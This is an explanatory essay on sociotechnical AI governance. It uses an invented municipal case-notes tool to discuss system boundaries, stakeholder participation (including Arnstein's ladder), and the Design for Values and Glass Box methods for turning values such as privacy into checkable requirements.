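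The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the whole of a social concept. Under a US guideline, an employer comes under suspicion of discrimination if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of another. Researchers have turned that threshold into a measure of fairness. In law it is only a first step. The employer can then argue that its test is relevant to the job, and the other side can propose an equally effective test that discriminates less.

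The portability trap is the mistake of assuming that code that works in one setting will work in another, where it may give misleading results. Selbst and colleagues describe light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa. The equipment failed partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Even two courts in the same country may differ too much to use the same risk score.

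The framing trap is modelling only part of a system when the whole system has to be fair. Suppose a risk score recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow it for 18 of the 20 in one group and 10 of the 20 in the other, and detain nobody else. The score recommends detention at the same rate for both groups, but the court detains 18 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other.

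Dobbe and Wolters object that this work offers only high-level advice without empirical grounding. The objection is fair, since a few well-chosen examples can't show how often each error occurs. The traps also overlap; the guarded mother, for example, could illustrate framing as well as ripple effects. They are still useful as questions in a meeting, because nobody there needs to decide which trap a problem belongs to.

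### Where to draw the boundary

Anyone who takes these warnings seriously soon has the opposite problem of including too much. The tool needs a phone, the phone needs cobalt, and what the mother tells a social worker may depend on what her own mother told her about social workers. If all of this belongs to the system, a description of it has no clear limit.

A system can be described at several levels. Kudina and van de Poel give the example of banking, which researchers can study worldwide or in a single country, bank or branch. In a hospital that uses AI to warn staff when a patient is getting worse, a description of the ward might show that nurses ignore the alarm because it sounds forty times a shift. A description of the hospital might explain why the ward has so few nurses, and a description of the country might explain why every hospital bought the same product. Someone investigating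 why staff missed a patient's decline would start with the ward, while a regulator would start with the country.

Within a level, Kroes and colleagues include only what is both necessary for the system's intended function and open to design. This excludes a lot, but they admit that it works only while people agree on the function. The municipality sees a case note as something that takes or saves time, the court treats it as evidence, and the mother sees it as an account of her life. If the function is "produce notes quickly", the family court is unnecessary and is left out of the description, even though the false sentence does its harm there.

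Selbst and colleagues would draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element and state which parts are in focus. They accept that including the whole network would destroy the benefits of abstraction, but they don't say when to stop adding elements.

A workable way to decide when to stop adding to the description is to start from a written question. The municipality could ask, "How could a note misrepresent a family, and who could prevent or correct that?" An element belongs in the description if a change in it could alter the answer and somebody involved could change it, replace it or guard against it. The description is complete when adding another element would not affect any decision it is meant to inform.

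By this rule, the description should include the court. It should also include the foundation model, because the department can demand notice of updates even though it can't alter the model. It should leave out the electricity grid, since a power cut would stop notes from being produced but wouldn't distort them. It should also leave out cobalt mines, unless the question is whether to buy sixty new phones.

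Whoever chooses the question also sets the system's boundary, and can leave out inconvenient things. Kroes and colleagues warn that practical boundaries tend to follow the existing division of labour, which may itself be the problem. An IT unit might be responsible only for the records software, and a court only for what happens once it receives the report, so that nobody checks the mother's sentence as it passes from one to the other. The department should therefore write down what it left out and why, and let people outside the department dispute the list.

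### The case notes described

The table contains the answer to the municipality's question for the invented example. The last column lists people who could act, but it does not yet establish who is responsible.

| Where | Element | Building block | How it could affect the family | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Transcription and drafting model | Artificial agent if it adapts, otherwise technology | Drops "some evenings" | Provider |
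| Core | Instructions on length and headings | Technical rule | A short limit squeezes out qualifications | Provider, at the department's request |
| Core | Social worker | Human agent | Signs a wrong draft when tired | She and her manager |
| Core | Mother | Human agent | Speaks guardedly, or never learns that she could ask to see the note | Department, by informing her |
| Institutional | Law on records and personal data | Institution | Decides whether she can have a note corrected | Legislature |
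| Institutional | Duty to answer for signed notes | Institution | Puts the blame on the signer without giving her time to check | Professional body and department |
| Institutional | Budget that counts on saved hours | Institution | Turns checking time into extra visits | Municipal council |
| Institutional | Habit of signing drafts that look about right | Institution | Lets small distortions through | Team and manager |
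| Linguistic | Template headings | Institution and technical rule | Present a request for help as a risk | Department |
| Linguistic | Languages and dialects on visits | Human agents and their habits | Cause more errors for some families | Provider, by testing; department, by using interpreters |
| Linguistic | The name "assistant" | Institution | Encourages staff to trust drafts | Provider and department |
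| Material | Records software | Technology | Keeps the note but not the words behind it | Department and software supplier |
| Material | Phone and microphone | Technology | Miss words in a noisy kitchen | Department |
| Material | Foundation model and its data centre | Technology | An update changes the wording of notes | Provider's supplier |
| Material | Data workers | Human agents | Label some accents badly | Provider and its suppliers |
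| Downstream | Colleague who writes the court report | Human agent | Copies the sentence without its context | Department |
| Downstream | Family court and its rules of evidence | Human agents and institution | Treats the sentence as the mother's own words | Court; department, by marking drafted notes |

The department could act on most of these rows without changing the model. For example, it could add a field for the parent's own words, or stop counting the saved hours twice, once as time for checking and once as time for visits.

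Steen and colleagues recommend a drawing with feedback loops, because a table can't show how information travels. In their example, soldiers steer robots by what the cameras show, but in the larger drawing reports also go up to commanders, back to the software's developers and into the law. In the municipality's drawing, an arrow would run from the visit through the note to the court, but none would run back. If the judge discovered that the mother had said "some evenings", the social worker and the provider might not hear of it, in which case the tool would keep making the same mistake in other families' notes.

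## Identifying the stakeholders and giving them a say

The municipality now knows which people could change each part of its note-taking arrangements, but it has not yet asked which of them should have a say. So far it has treated the mother, who has the most to lose from a wrong note, only as someone to inform.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum lists the people who need to understand what AI can do and what risks it brings: developers, policymakers, providers, end-users and bystanders. "Bystanders" is the most useful term because it covers people who never chose to be involved with the system. In the case-notes example, they include the children, a father who lives elsewhere and whom the mother describes, and a neighbour whose name comes up. Dignum also draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that bases a person's identity on relationships with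 others. On this view, every member of a community, including children, deserves to be heard.

A department that works from Dignum's list could still miss people who strongly influence the system or are affected by it. Data workers label the recordings used to train speech recognition, and they may know which accents cause errors. Procurement staff write the contract, so they decide whether the provider must announce updates and whether it may train its models on families' words. The municipality's insurer could insist that the department keep recordings, or refuse to cover machine-drafted records. A professional body that can discipline social workers for bad notes affects how carefully they check them. Relatives may be affected by a court decision that rests partly on what a note says about them.

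Some of these people are secondary stakeholders, whom *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) defines as those who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They therefore have no contract terms to invoke when something goes wrong.

The word "developer" also covers several roles. Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*, explain to social workers who decides what in a technology company. A product manager chooses which user problem the team works on next. Engineers estimate what a feature would cost, and an expensive one may be dropped without anyone formally rejecting it. Designers choose the defaults on each screen, and data scientists choose the measure of success. In a note-taking tool, a designer decides whether the draft appears beside the transcript or alone, which could affect how well a tired social worker checks it.

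### Two ways to sort them

*Value Sensitive Design*, which describes a method for considering human values when designing technology, divides stakeholders into direct and indirect. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else its use affects. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, often thought about insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but too little about patients and their privacy.

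An experiment in the same paper illustrates why direct stakeholders can't simply speak for everyone else. Researchers covered an office window with a large screen showing live video of the view outside, to find out whether the video would do office workers as much good as the real view. They realised that the camera was also filming people who crossed the plaza without knowing it, so they surveyed 750 of these passers-by, interviewed another 30 in depth, and put some of the same questions to the people in the office. Men in the plaza were more likely than men watching the screen to worry about where people's images might appear. The researchers found no such difference among women. Whether people were being filmed or watching the screen therefore seems to have affected men's concern but not women's, which the researchers could not have learned by asking only the people in the office.

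Direct and indirect stakeholders are hard to tell apart in practice. The mother talks in front of the phone but never sees the draft, while the judge reads the tool's output and may not know that a tool was involved. The distinction is more useful for finding overlooked stakeholders than for deciding who matters most.

In 1997, management researchers proposed a way to rank stakeholders by their power over the organisation and the legitimacy and urgency of their claim. Anyone with at least one of these attributes is a stakeholder, and managers tend to give most attention to those with all three. The theory describes whom managers notice, which isn't the same as whom they should notice. A provider that threatens to suspend the service over an unpaid invoice has all three attributes. The mother has a legitimate claim but no power, and her claim only becomes urgent eight months after the visit,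 when the sentence reaches the family court, long after the department chose its tool.

Later researchers argued that urgency doesn't help identify stakeholders, and the mother's case supports them. A department can still use the test in reverse, by looking for people with a legitimate claim but no power and then considering what power to give them.

### From a list to a configuration

Besides a complete list of stakeholders, the department needs the stakeholder configuration, which sets out who holds which role around a system, what each can decide, and who answers to whom. The term is not Dignum's, but it gives practical form to her question of who can influence which decisions. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists a lack of power to act as one of four common barriers to responsible AI. Another is the habit of seeing development as a supply chain of separate modules, in which people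 can easily come to feel responsible only for their own part.

The table records the configuration if the municipality buys the note-taking tool centrally.

| Role | What they can decide | What they know | What they risk | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who buys the tool | Which tool to buy, and what to do with the saved hours | Caseloads and budgets | A failed project | Head of social work |
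| Procurement officer | Which bids qualify, and the contract terms | Prices, contract law, data security | A legal challenge from a losing bidder | Head of finance |
| Provider's product manager | Which problems to fix next | Requests from all customers | Lost sales | The provider's management |
| Data worker | How to label an unclear recording | Which speech is hard to label | Rejected work and lost pay | A contractor |
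| Social worker | Whether to correct and sign a draft | What the family said | Discipline over a false record | Her manager and professional body |
| Mother | Whether to allow recording, if somebody asks her | What she meant | Losing her children | Nobody, as far as the tool is concerned |
| Children | Nothing | What life at home is like | Losing their home, or staying in a dangerous one | Nobody |
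| Family court judge | How much weight to give the note | The report, but not the visit | An unjust ruling | A higher court |

People who know little about what happens on visits choose the tool, and those who were at the visit have no influence over the choice. The last column also shows that nobody is accountable to the mother.

Suppose instead that the social workers choose the tool. The sixty social workers elect five colleagues to try two products on visits they remember well, and the procurement officer then signs a contract for the one they choose. Product A saves 20 minutes a note but seriously distorts 6 per cent of notes. Product B saves 12 minutes a note and seriously distorts 3 per cent. Over 600 notes a week, A saves 200 hours and produces 36 distorted notes, while B saves 120 hours and produces 18.

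A central buyer who considers only the hours saved would probably choose A. The five social workers would be more likely to discover the distortions, but they might choose A anyway. It would save each of them another 80 minutes a week, but each would also sign roughly one more distorted note every three weeks. Many people still working at nine in the evening would accept that. Families, who may get none of the saved time, would presumably prefer B.

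The two configurations also differ in what happens when someone finds a fault. A social worker who notices that the centrally bought tool drops phrases like "some evenings" reports it to a help desk, which tells the contract manager, who tells the provider. As Yoo and colleagues point out, one agency's request is one of many, and the provider may never schedule it. The five elected colleagues could rewrite the department's template that week and warn everyone else. But they would have no more control over the provider's model than a central buyer unless the contract gave it to them. Procurement staff know how to write such a clause and social workers usually don't, so the procurement officer remains important even when the professionals choose the tool.

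Almost nothing changes for the mother. Social workers may represent her interests better than a central buyer would, but their interests also differ from hers. For instance, they might prefer a product that deletes recordings immediately, because a recording can expose their mistakes as well as the tool's. The mother's position improves only if she can decide something that matters, such as whether the note goes into the file before she has read it.

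A profession can also have a permanent role in the sociotechnical system. In England, the health service's standards require both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that deploys it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, in addition to any other legal duties they have. Yoo and colleagues describe the officer as a senior registered clinician accountable for the system's safety documentation. They want social workers to hold decision-making roles in technology companies and public agencies too, because developers now often consult practitioners without letting them decide.

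### Arnstein's ladder

People use the word "participation" for anything from receiving a leaflet to running the organisation. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight degrees of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had seen officials use the word loosely. She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is an "empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The right-hand column applies her rungs to the case-notes example.

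| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it could mean for parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | They join a panel that exists to endorse the tool |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Those who object attend a session on overcoming their fear of recording |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | They receive a leaflet after the purchase |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | They answer a survey, which the department may ignore |
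| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two of them sit on a board of nine |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | They negotiate the rules on recordings with the department |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | They hold most seats on the board that makes those rules |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Their own organisation manages the recordings |

Arnstein's examples show how consultation can fail even when officials ask people what they want. In repeated surveys, mothers in poor neighbourhoods said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most of them answered without knowing what else was available, and assumed that they might get something if they asked for something small. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, Arnstein suggests, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Similarly, parents surveyed about the wording of a consent form may not mention that they would rather have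 no recording at all.

By this standard, Dignum's own proposals are modest. In her keynote, she says that responsible AI depends partly on who is involved in designing it, and she calls for awareness and training so that everyone can participate. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* recommends basic education about AI, more diverse development teams and open participation through bodies such as ethics boards. Education helps people ask better questions, but on Arnstein's ladder it counts as informing. An advisory body such as Amsterdam's Participation Council stays on the tokenistic rungs as long as officials may decline its advice. Since Dignum holds that AI is mostly about structures of power, she should probably ask for more.

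Still, participation on a low rung can produce real change. In Arnstein's example of consultation, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers were overcharging them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to replace the consumer education with new credit institutions. Arnstein also admits that neither citizens nor officials are a uniform group, and that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs.

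The top rung of the ladder is not always the best one either. If parents controlled case notes, a violent parent could delete the evidence of violence. Children's interests sometimes conflict with their parents', and a court needs a record that neither side can rewrite. The department would do better to choose a rung for each decision than one for the whole system. For example, parents could share control over how long the department keeps recordings, and have a right to add their own account to a note but not to remove the social worker's.

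### What AI developers do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the reasons that published guidance gives for involving stakeholders with what happens in commercial development. They analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including UNESCO, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. The organisations recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power (26 organisations), understand the setting in which people will use a system (26), anticipate risks (22), increase public understanding and trust (16), and enable outside scrutiny (15).

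Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one specific system that each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Their reasons for involving stakeholders were more commercial. Fifty-eight per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 per cent wanted a more usable product, but only 11 per cent wanted to give agency to the people the system affected. The outside groups they involved most often were typical end-users (58 per cent) and domain experts (23 per cent). Twenty-eight per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent involved it. Thirty-two per cent said their system affected non-users, who are in the mother's position, but only 11 per cent involved them.

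Those pairs of percentages could describe different systems, so the breakdown in the paper's appendix is more informative. Converted into counts, it shows that practitioners expected 37 systems to affect the public and involved the public in three of them. They expected 42 systems to affect non-users and involved non-users in six. Kallina and colleagues found no significant difference in involvement between these systems and the rest, and conclude that developers rarely involve affected groups without commercial importance, even when they foresee an impact. The counts support that conclusion, but they are too small to establish that foreseeing an impact makes no difference. Practitioners involved the public in three of the 37 systems they expected to affect it and in two of the other 93, and numbers this small could conceal a real effect.

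Stakeholder involvement mostly came late. The most common methods were prototype testing, at 42 per cent, and usability testing, at 41 per cent, which usually happen after the system's purpose has been decided. Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that they mainly involved outsiders at later stages. None had worked out a system's objectives together with its intended users or with affected non-users, and only three had asked outsiders whether management's objective was worth pursuing. A provider that works this way might ask parents whether they understand the consent screen without asking whether a phone should be recording in their kitchen.

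The interviews suggest some reasons. Eight interviewees thought input from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven thought it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Survey participants most often named the development team, senior executives and lawyers as the people who decide whom to involve, while only 14 per cent named an ethics owner.

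Kallina and colleagues propose using the law to change these incentives, for instance by requiring developers to report how affected communities helped to set a system's objective. Their data are only weak evidence that regulation would help. Practitioners in regulated industries involved affected non-users in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Regulated industries clearly involved their own legal and compliance teams more, at 59 per cent compared with 29 per cent elsewhere.

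The sample limits how far these figures generalise. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and others through their own online networks. Eighty-two per cent of participants were men, 84 per cent lived in Europe and 37 per cent in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who care about it, in which case the industry as a whole may do worse. But 78 per cent of participants had worked on AI for three years or less, and junior staff may not know whom their company consulted before they joined. The survey also covers only people who create AI systems, and leaves out the organisations that use them. A municipality that uses such a system, for example, can involve parents even if its provider never did.

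### Does participation change anything?

Critics of participation argue that it lends legitimacy to a design without giving participants power over it. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) uses the term "participation washing" for involvement that only serves to justify a design the developers had already settled on. Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026) reports the related complaint that communities supply data or approval but get no influence or benefit in return.

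Some evidence supports the critics. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health interventions, in which developers involved end users more often than any other group but never as decision-makers. Kallina and colleagues cite an analysis of 80 research articles on software that researchers developed with outside stakeholders, most of whom could not influence the core objectives.

Defenders reply that developers miss things that the people affected would notice. Algorithms already help decide where American child welfare agencies place children. According to *Which Humans?* (2025), leaving caseworkers, foster families and young people in care out of the design can lead to decisions that endanger those young people and drive caseworkers away. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that involving frontline users can improve task performance and uncover risks that developers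 alone would miss. *The Right to AI* (2025) gathers nine participatory projects with largely encouraging results. In one, patients and clinicians helped design medical AI, and the reported outcomes include less diagnostic bias. The paper also describes a participatory algorithm that, on historical data, produced more equitable outcomes than people had.

That last comparison, between an algorithm and people, shows that the algorithm did well, but one that experts designed alone might have done equally well. To isolate the effect of participation, somebody would have to build the same system with and without it, and few organisations want to pay for a system twice. People who compile such case collections also tend to hear about projects that somebody was proud enough to document.

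Mushkani mapped 131 projects with documented participation, and the results are very different from Kallina and colleagues'. Stakeholders took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in model training in only 16 and model development in nine. The difference comes mostly from how the projects were selected. Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects and excluded user testing that influenced no decision, which would rule out much of what commercial developers do. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe. The map therefore can't establish how common early participation is, but it does show that organisations can involve stakeholders early when they want to.

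*Participatory AI* (2025) presents Scandinavian case studies that show what participants can change. At one school, students annotated texts that researchers used to fine-tune a model, so the students' judgements directly shaped how it behaved. In a study of creative work, researchers interviewed 30 practitioners and had pairs of designers evaluate a prototype. They learned where AI undermined professional norms, but the study did not lead to a new design. Both sides of the dispute can cite real cases because participation can reveal a problem without giving anyone the means to fix it.

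Researchers who ask affected people about fairness usually have them pick from measures that experts already use, or choose between alternative models or predictions. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) instead investigates what criteria people without AI training create for themselves. This avoids the problem with Arnstein's playground surveys, where people could only choose among the options they knew about. However, experts then have to turn unfamiliar criteria into something they can measure, and concerns can easily get lost at that stage of design.

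A municipality can find out whether its meetings with parents achieve anything without building two systems. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger and counts influence as participation only if it is documented and can be linked to a change in the system or its governance. The department could write down its plan before it meets any parents, then record who objected to what, which decision the objection concerned, and what changed or why nothing did. If the plan is the same after six meetings, either it was already very good or the department wasn't listening. The ledger should also distinguish parents from organisations that speak for them.

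The department could test separately whether parents find errors that professionals miss. With the families' permission, it might give the drafts and recordings from 40 visits to five social workers and five parents who have been through such visits, with the two groups working apart. A reviewer would check every flagged passage against the recording, because a parent may object to an accurate sentence that is unflattering. Social workers may also defend a wrong sentence because it is familiar. Suppose the reviewer confirms 14 serious distortions from the social workers' list and 12 from the parents', with seven appearing on both lists. Of the 19 distortions found, five would have been caught only by the parents.

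If the parents had found no mistakes, the department would have less reason to ask for their help with checking, but not necessarily less reason to give them a say. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* also mentions a democratic right to participate, and a parent's claim to influence how the state records her family life doesn't depend on how well she spots mistakes. The department should pay the parents for the checking in any case, as it pays the social workers. Arnstein quotes a woman who noticed that whenever someone came to survey her, the surveyor earned three dollars an hour and her own washing didn't get done.

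## Turning values into requirements

Suppose the parents who met the department agreed on one demand, privacy. The provider's engineers could not build a system from that demand alone, because people can mean different things by it. One mother may mean that her neighbours must never hear about the visits, another that nobody should record her children, and the municipality's lawyer may mean only that the department complies with data protection law. Published guidelines do not solve this problem. In her 2022 keynote, Dignum says there are over 600 policy recommendations, guidelines and strategies on AI, and cites a study that found broad agreement on five principles, including privacy. She adds that organisations differ considerably in how they interpret and apply such principles.

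### From a value to something checkable

Dignum recommends Design for Values, a method that turns abstract values into norms, and norms into checkable requirements. A norm here is a concrete rule, and following it in a given context counts as respecting a value. The method involves three activities.

The designers start by identifying the values at stake. Dignum wants them to document how they elicited these values and whom they asked, since a different group might have named different ones.

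They then decide how to settle the moral questions that will come up in use: by algorithm, user control or regulation. Dignum's *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) had already proposed alternative ways to make artificial systems behave ethically. The case-notes tool could use all three. The mother decides whether the social worker may record (user control), a municipal rule limits how long the department keeps the audio (regulation), and the tool replaces a neighbour's name with "a neighbour" (algorithm). A mother who fears losing her children may not feel free to refuse a social worker, so user control may be less respectful than it sounds. A department that relies on her consent has to make refusal easy and keep it out of her file.

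Finally, the designers link each value to norms and each norm to requirements. The table shows these links for privacy in the case-notes example. All the numbers are invented.

| Norm | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The parent decides whether the tool records | Every recording has a consent entry from before the audio starts | Compare the two times for every file |
| The department keeps no more than it needs | The system deletes audio 30 days after the social worker signs the note, but keeps the passages behind statements under "Risks" for 12 months | Search for overdue files every night |
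| Only people working on the case may listen | At most four named people can open a recording | Compare the access log with the list of names |
| Notes do not needlessly expose people outside the household | At most 2 in 100 drafts name such a person | Read 200 drafts a month |

People can read the hierarchy downward to see what the software must do to protect privacy, or upward to see what each requirement is for. An engineer who wants to save storage by dropping the access log can read upward to find out which norm that would undermine.

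The 30-day limit shows why the numbers need discussion. At 600 visits a week, the department would hold about 2,600 recordings at any time under this limit, compared with 21,000 if it kept everything for the eight months until the mother's statement reaches the family court. The exception for statements under "Risks" is a compromise that keeps the proof she may need there. If visits last 45 minutes and the kept passages average two minutes, the department stores 20 hours of audio a week for the long term instead of 450. The compromise fails if the tool files her statement under "Support requested", because the system will then delete the proof.

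In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022) work through another privacy example, in which a public body considers a voice-controlled home system for elderly care. They tie each norm to a value, a stakeholder and a feature of the system, such as processing recordings on a remote server. Their example has six features and four stakeholders, so an assessor has 24 combinations to consider for each value, though many may not matter. The assessor finds that the supplier processes recordings remotely to collect marketing data, which the service does not need. The buyer rejects the system despite its high marks for safety. Within each category the worst score counts, so a supplier can't make up for a serious failure by doing something less important well. The supplier learns from the assessment that it needs to process the recordings in the home.

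### The Glass Box

A department that rents its tool usually can't inspect the model inside. In *The Glass Box Approach*, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2019) proposed a way to check such a system against values. They also describe it, with two colleagues, in *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019). In the interpretation stage, people build a hierarchy like the one above, with requirements that concern only the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, they check those requirements by formal proof, simulation or monitoring. Because these checks don't require access to the model, a buyer can hold two completely different products to the same standard.

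The link between the levels has the form "X counts as Y in context C". Take C to be an ordinary home visit, and write ⇒ for "counts as, in context C". For one recording, let *c* mean that consent came first, *d* that the system deleted the audio on time, and *a* that only the named people opened it. The department might agree on three statements:

- *c* ⇒ K (the parent kept control)
- *d* and *a* ⇒ L (the department limited exposure)
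- K and L ⇒ P (the department respected privacy)

Suppose a curious colleague from another team opened the file. Then *c* and *d* are true and *a* is false, so the department can infer K but not L, and without L it can't infer P. It also can't infer that it violated privacy, because the statements give one sufficient way to respect privacy and there could be others. If the department wants every failed check to count as a violation, it has to say so.

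Context matters just as much. In an emergency, such as when a child is missing, the department might allow any social worker on duty to open the file after entering a reason. The same entry in the access log would then comply with the rule. But somebody has to decide that there is an emergency, and the monitor will be easy to get around if anyone can declare one.

Aler Tubella and colleagues apply the method to a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. One of their norms obliges the bank to grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30 per cent of the customer's expected income. Another requires the same decision for customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000. Each norm is reasonable, but together they would oblige the bank to lend to people who can't pay it back. Suppose several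 customers of the same age want the same loan, at $900 a month. One who earns $3,010 would pay 29.9 per cent of her income, so the bank must accept her. One who earns $2,950 would pay 30.5 per cent, but the bank must accept her too because her income is within $100 of the first customer's. The same applies to a third who earns $2,860, and so on down, as long as each applicant earns at most $100 less than the one before.

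Aler Tubella and colleagues offer these norms only as illustrations, and the flaw supports their method, because nobody could have found it in a bank's promise to be fair. They note that a cap on mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate has a similar problem. It works well until that rate falls to zero, when the cap becomes zero too.

### What the checks miss

Some requirements are easy to build in but hard to check. A bank can train a neural network on its past decisions so that similar customers tend to get similar answers, but to check that they do, it would have to compare decisions with one another, and 10,000 decisions make about 50 million pairs. Aler Tubella and colleagues admit that such checks become very inefficient. Accuracy is similarly hard to check in the case-notes tool. Software can compare two timestamps for every file, but somebody has to listen to the recording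 to notice that "some evenings" is missing, and they will do that only if the department has written a requirement about such qualifications.

Other things never appear in the inputs or outputs. The consent entry shows that the mother agreed, but not whether she felt able to refuse, and no log records what she kept to herself because the phone was on. The checks also can't show whether the norms interpret the value well. For example, a department that defined privacy as "the supplier has a security certificate" would pass its privacy checks every day.

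Brännström and colleagues, from Dignum's own group, identify two limits of the method. Experts have to redo the interpretation for every application and may arrive at different results. The focus on measurable requirements also confines the method to technical compliance, although AI is a sociotechnical system. Their framework makes the norms reusable and adds questionnaires for matters that software can't measure, such as how an organisation makes decisions. As of 2022, they had not yet tested it in the field.

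*Beyond the Digital Judge* also objects to automated compliance in general, on the grounds that breaking a rule is sometimes desirable and a system with no grasp of why people comply will treat every breach alike. In the case-notes example, the nosy colleague and the social worker looking for a missing child would set off the same alarm. A person therefore has to review the alarms, and the department has to give her time to do it.

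Practical tools are still limited. A student thesis, *Auditing the Moral Bounds of AI Systems*, implements the observation stage. But according to *Supporting Value-Aware Software Engineering Through Traceability and Value Tactics* (2025), software engineering has no mature approach to treating human values as a primary concern, partly because values are often too vaguely defined to break down into requirements and tests.

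### Does what is right depend on the situation?

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum argues that objective, rational reasoning cannot always identify the right way to proceed, because what is right depends on the situation and the people in it. This goes much further than allowing exceptions for emergencies.

Dignum draws partly on Ubuntu, in which an action is right if it connects people rather than separating them. In the Ubuntu-inspired account she quotes from the philosopher Metz, people have dignity because they can relate to others in a communal way, whereas the Kantian tradition behind much human rights thinking bases dignity on people's ability to govern themselves. She suggests extending to AI a rule that others proposed for medicine, under which breaching an ethical principle is justifiable if the breach will probably enhance communal relationships. Her other source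 is relational ethics, which grew out of a feminist ethics of care and focuses on what a particular relationship requires instead of seeking a general solution.

The mother's case shows why this is appealing, since no single rule about recording would suit her on every visit. On the first visit, a phone recording on the kitchen table may make the conversation feel like a police interview. By the fifth, she may have seen her words in a court report and want every visit recorded.

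Dignum therefore writes that "ethics by design" has a "very techno-solutionist ring to it". Three years earlier, however, she and her co-authors had listed Ethics by Design, which they defined as building ethical reasoning into systems, as one of three areas of responsible AI. Her criticism seems to conflict even more with her own method, Design for Values, which ends in requirements that people fix in advance. If the right action depends on who is present, those requirements will sometimes be wrong.

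Dignum's answer, in the same 2022 paper, is that the definition of a requirement such as transparency should depend on how people use the system, rather than being fixed for all AI systems. The formal method allows this because "counts as" always refers to a context. The requirements can also change over time. Umeå University's *AI Glass Box*, the page of a research project that ran from 2019 to 2024, gives the aim as monitoring systems against a "continuously evolving societal optimum". On this reading, a requirement records what people in one setting have agreed so far, and they can revise it.

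That reply covers differences between kinds of situation, such as an ordinary visit and an emergency. It doesn't cover a particular visit between this mother and this social worker, because a context in the formal sense is a category that someone defined beforehand. In a single case, requirements can only settle who decides. The department can require the social worker to ask about recording at every visit and leave the answer to the mother.

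Relational ethics also has a weakness that fixed requirements help with. The more powerful person will usually be the one who judges whether a breach would enhance the relationship. A social worker might sincerely believe that recording without asking would spare everyone an awkward moment. The mother is better off with a rule that the social worker can't waive. The department could therefore make consent and the right to see the note absolute, and let staff depart from other requirements if they give a reason. If staff depart from a requirement in three of 600 notes a week, those are probably exceptions, but if they do so in 90, the requirement is probably wrong.

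### Can anyone embed a value in AI?

Design for Values seems to assume that designers can put a value into a system, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. Ibo van de Poel argued that they can in the same 2020 work in which he proposed the extra building blocks for AI systems. He says an artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and its proper use promotes the value because of that design, as with a sea dike and safety. A bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it to kill, and a badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to improve anyone's. Van de Poel distinguishes the embodied value from the value designers intended and the value people realise in practice. He also applies the account to whole systems, which can embody privacy because of a few components designed for it, and those may be rules for staff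 as well as code.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reply that values and code are different kinds of thing. A value is something people consider important, and its meaning changes. Respect for persons, for instance, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Code can't contain something whose meaning changes like this. People attribute values to a system because of its effects, which come from the code together with everything around it.

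In their clearest example, a social network showed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology to fewer women than men. The code contained no preference for men, but the algorithm kept costs down, and advertisements cost more to show to young women because advertisers compete harder to reach them.

Johnson and Verdicchio also use Israel's Iron Dome against van de Poel. Suppose the missile defence works as its designers intended until Hamas finds a tactic that gets through. The code has not changed, so they ask whether the value of defending Israeli lives has now left the system, and who removed it. Van de Poel can answer that a design may embody a value without realising it, just as a dike overtopped by an exceptional flood was still built for safety. His answer gets weaker if the new tactic becomes normal, because he then has to say which circumstances are appropriate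 for judging the design, and the design itself does not determine which ones are.

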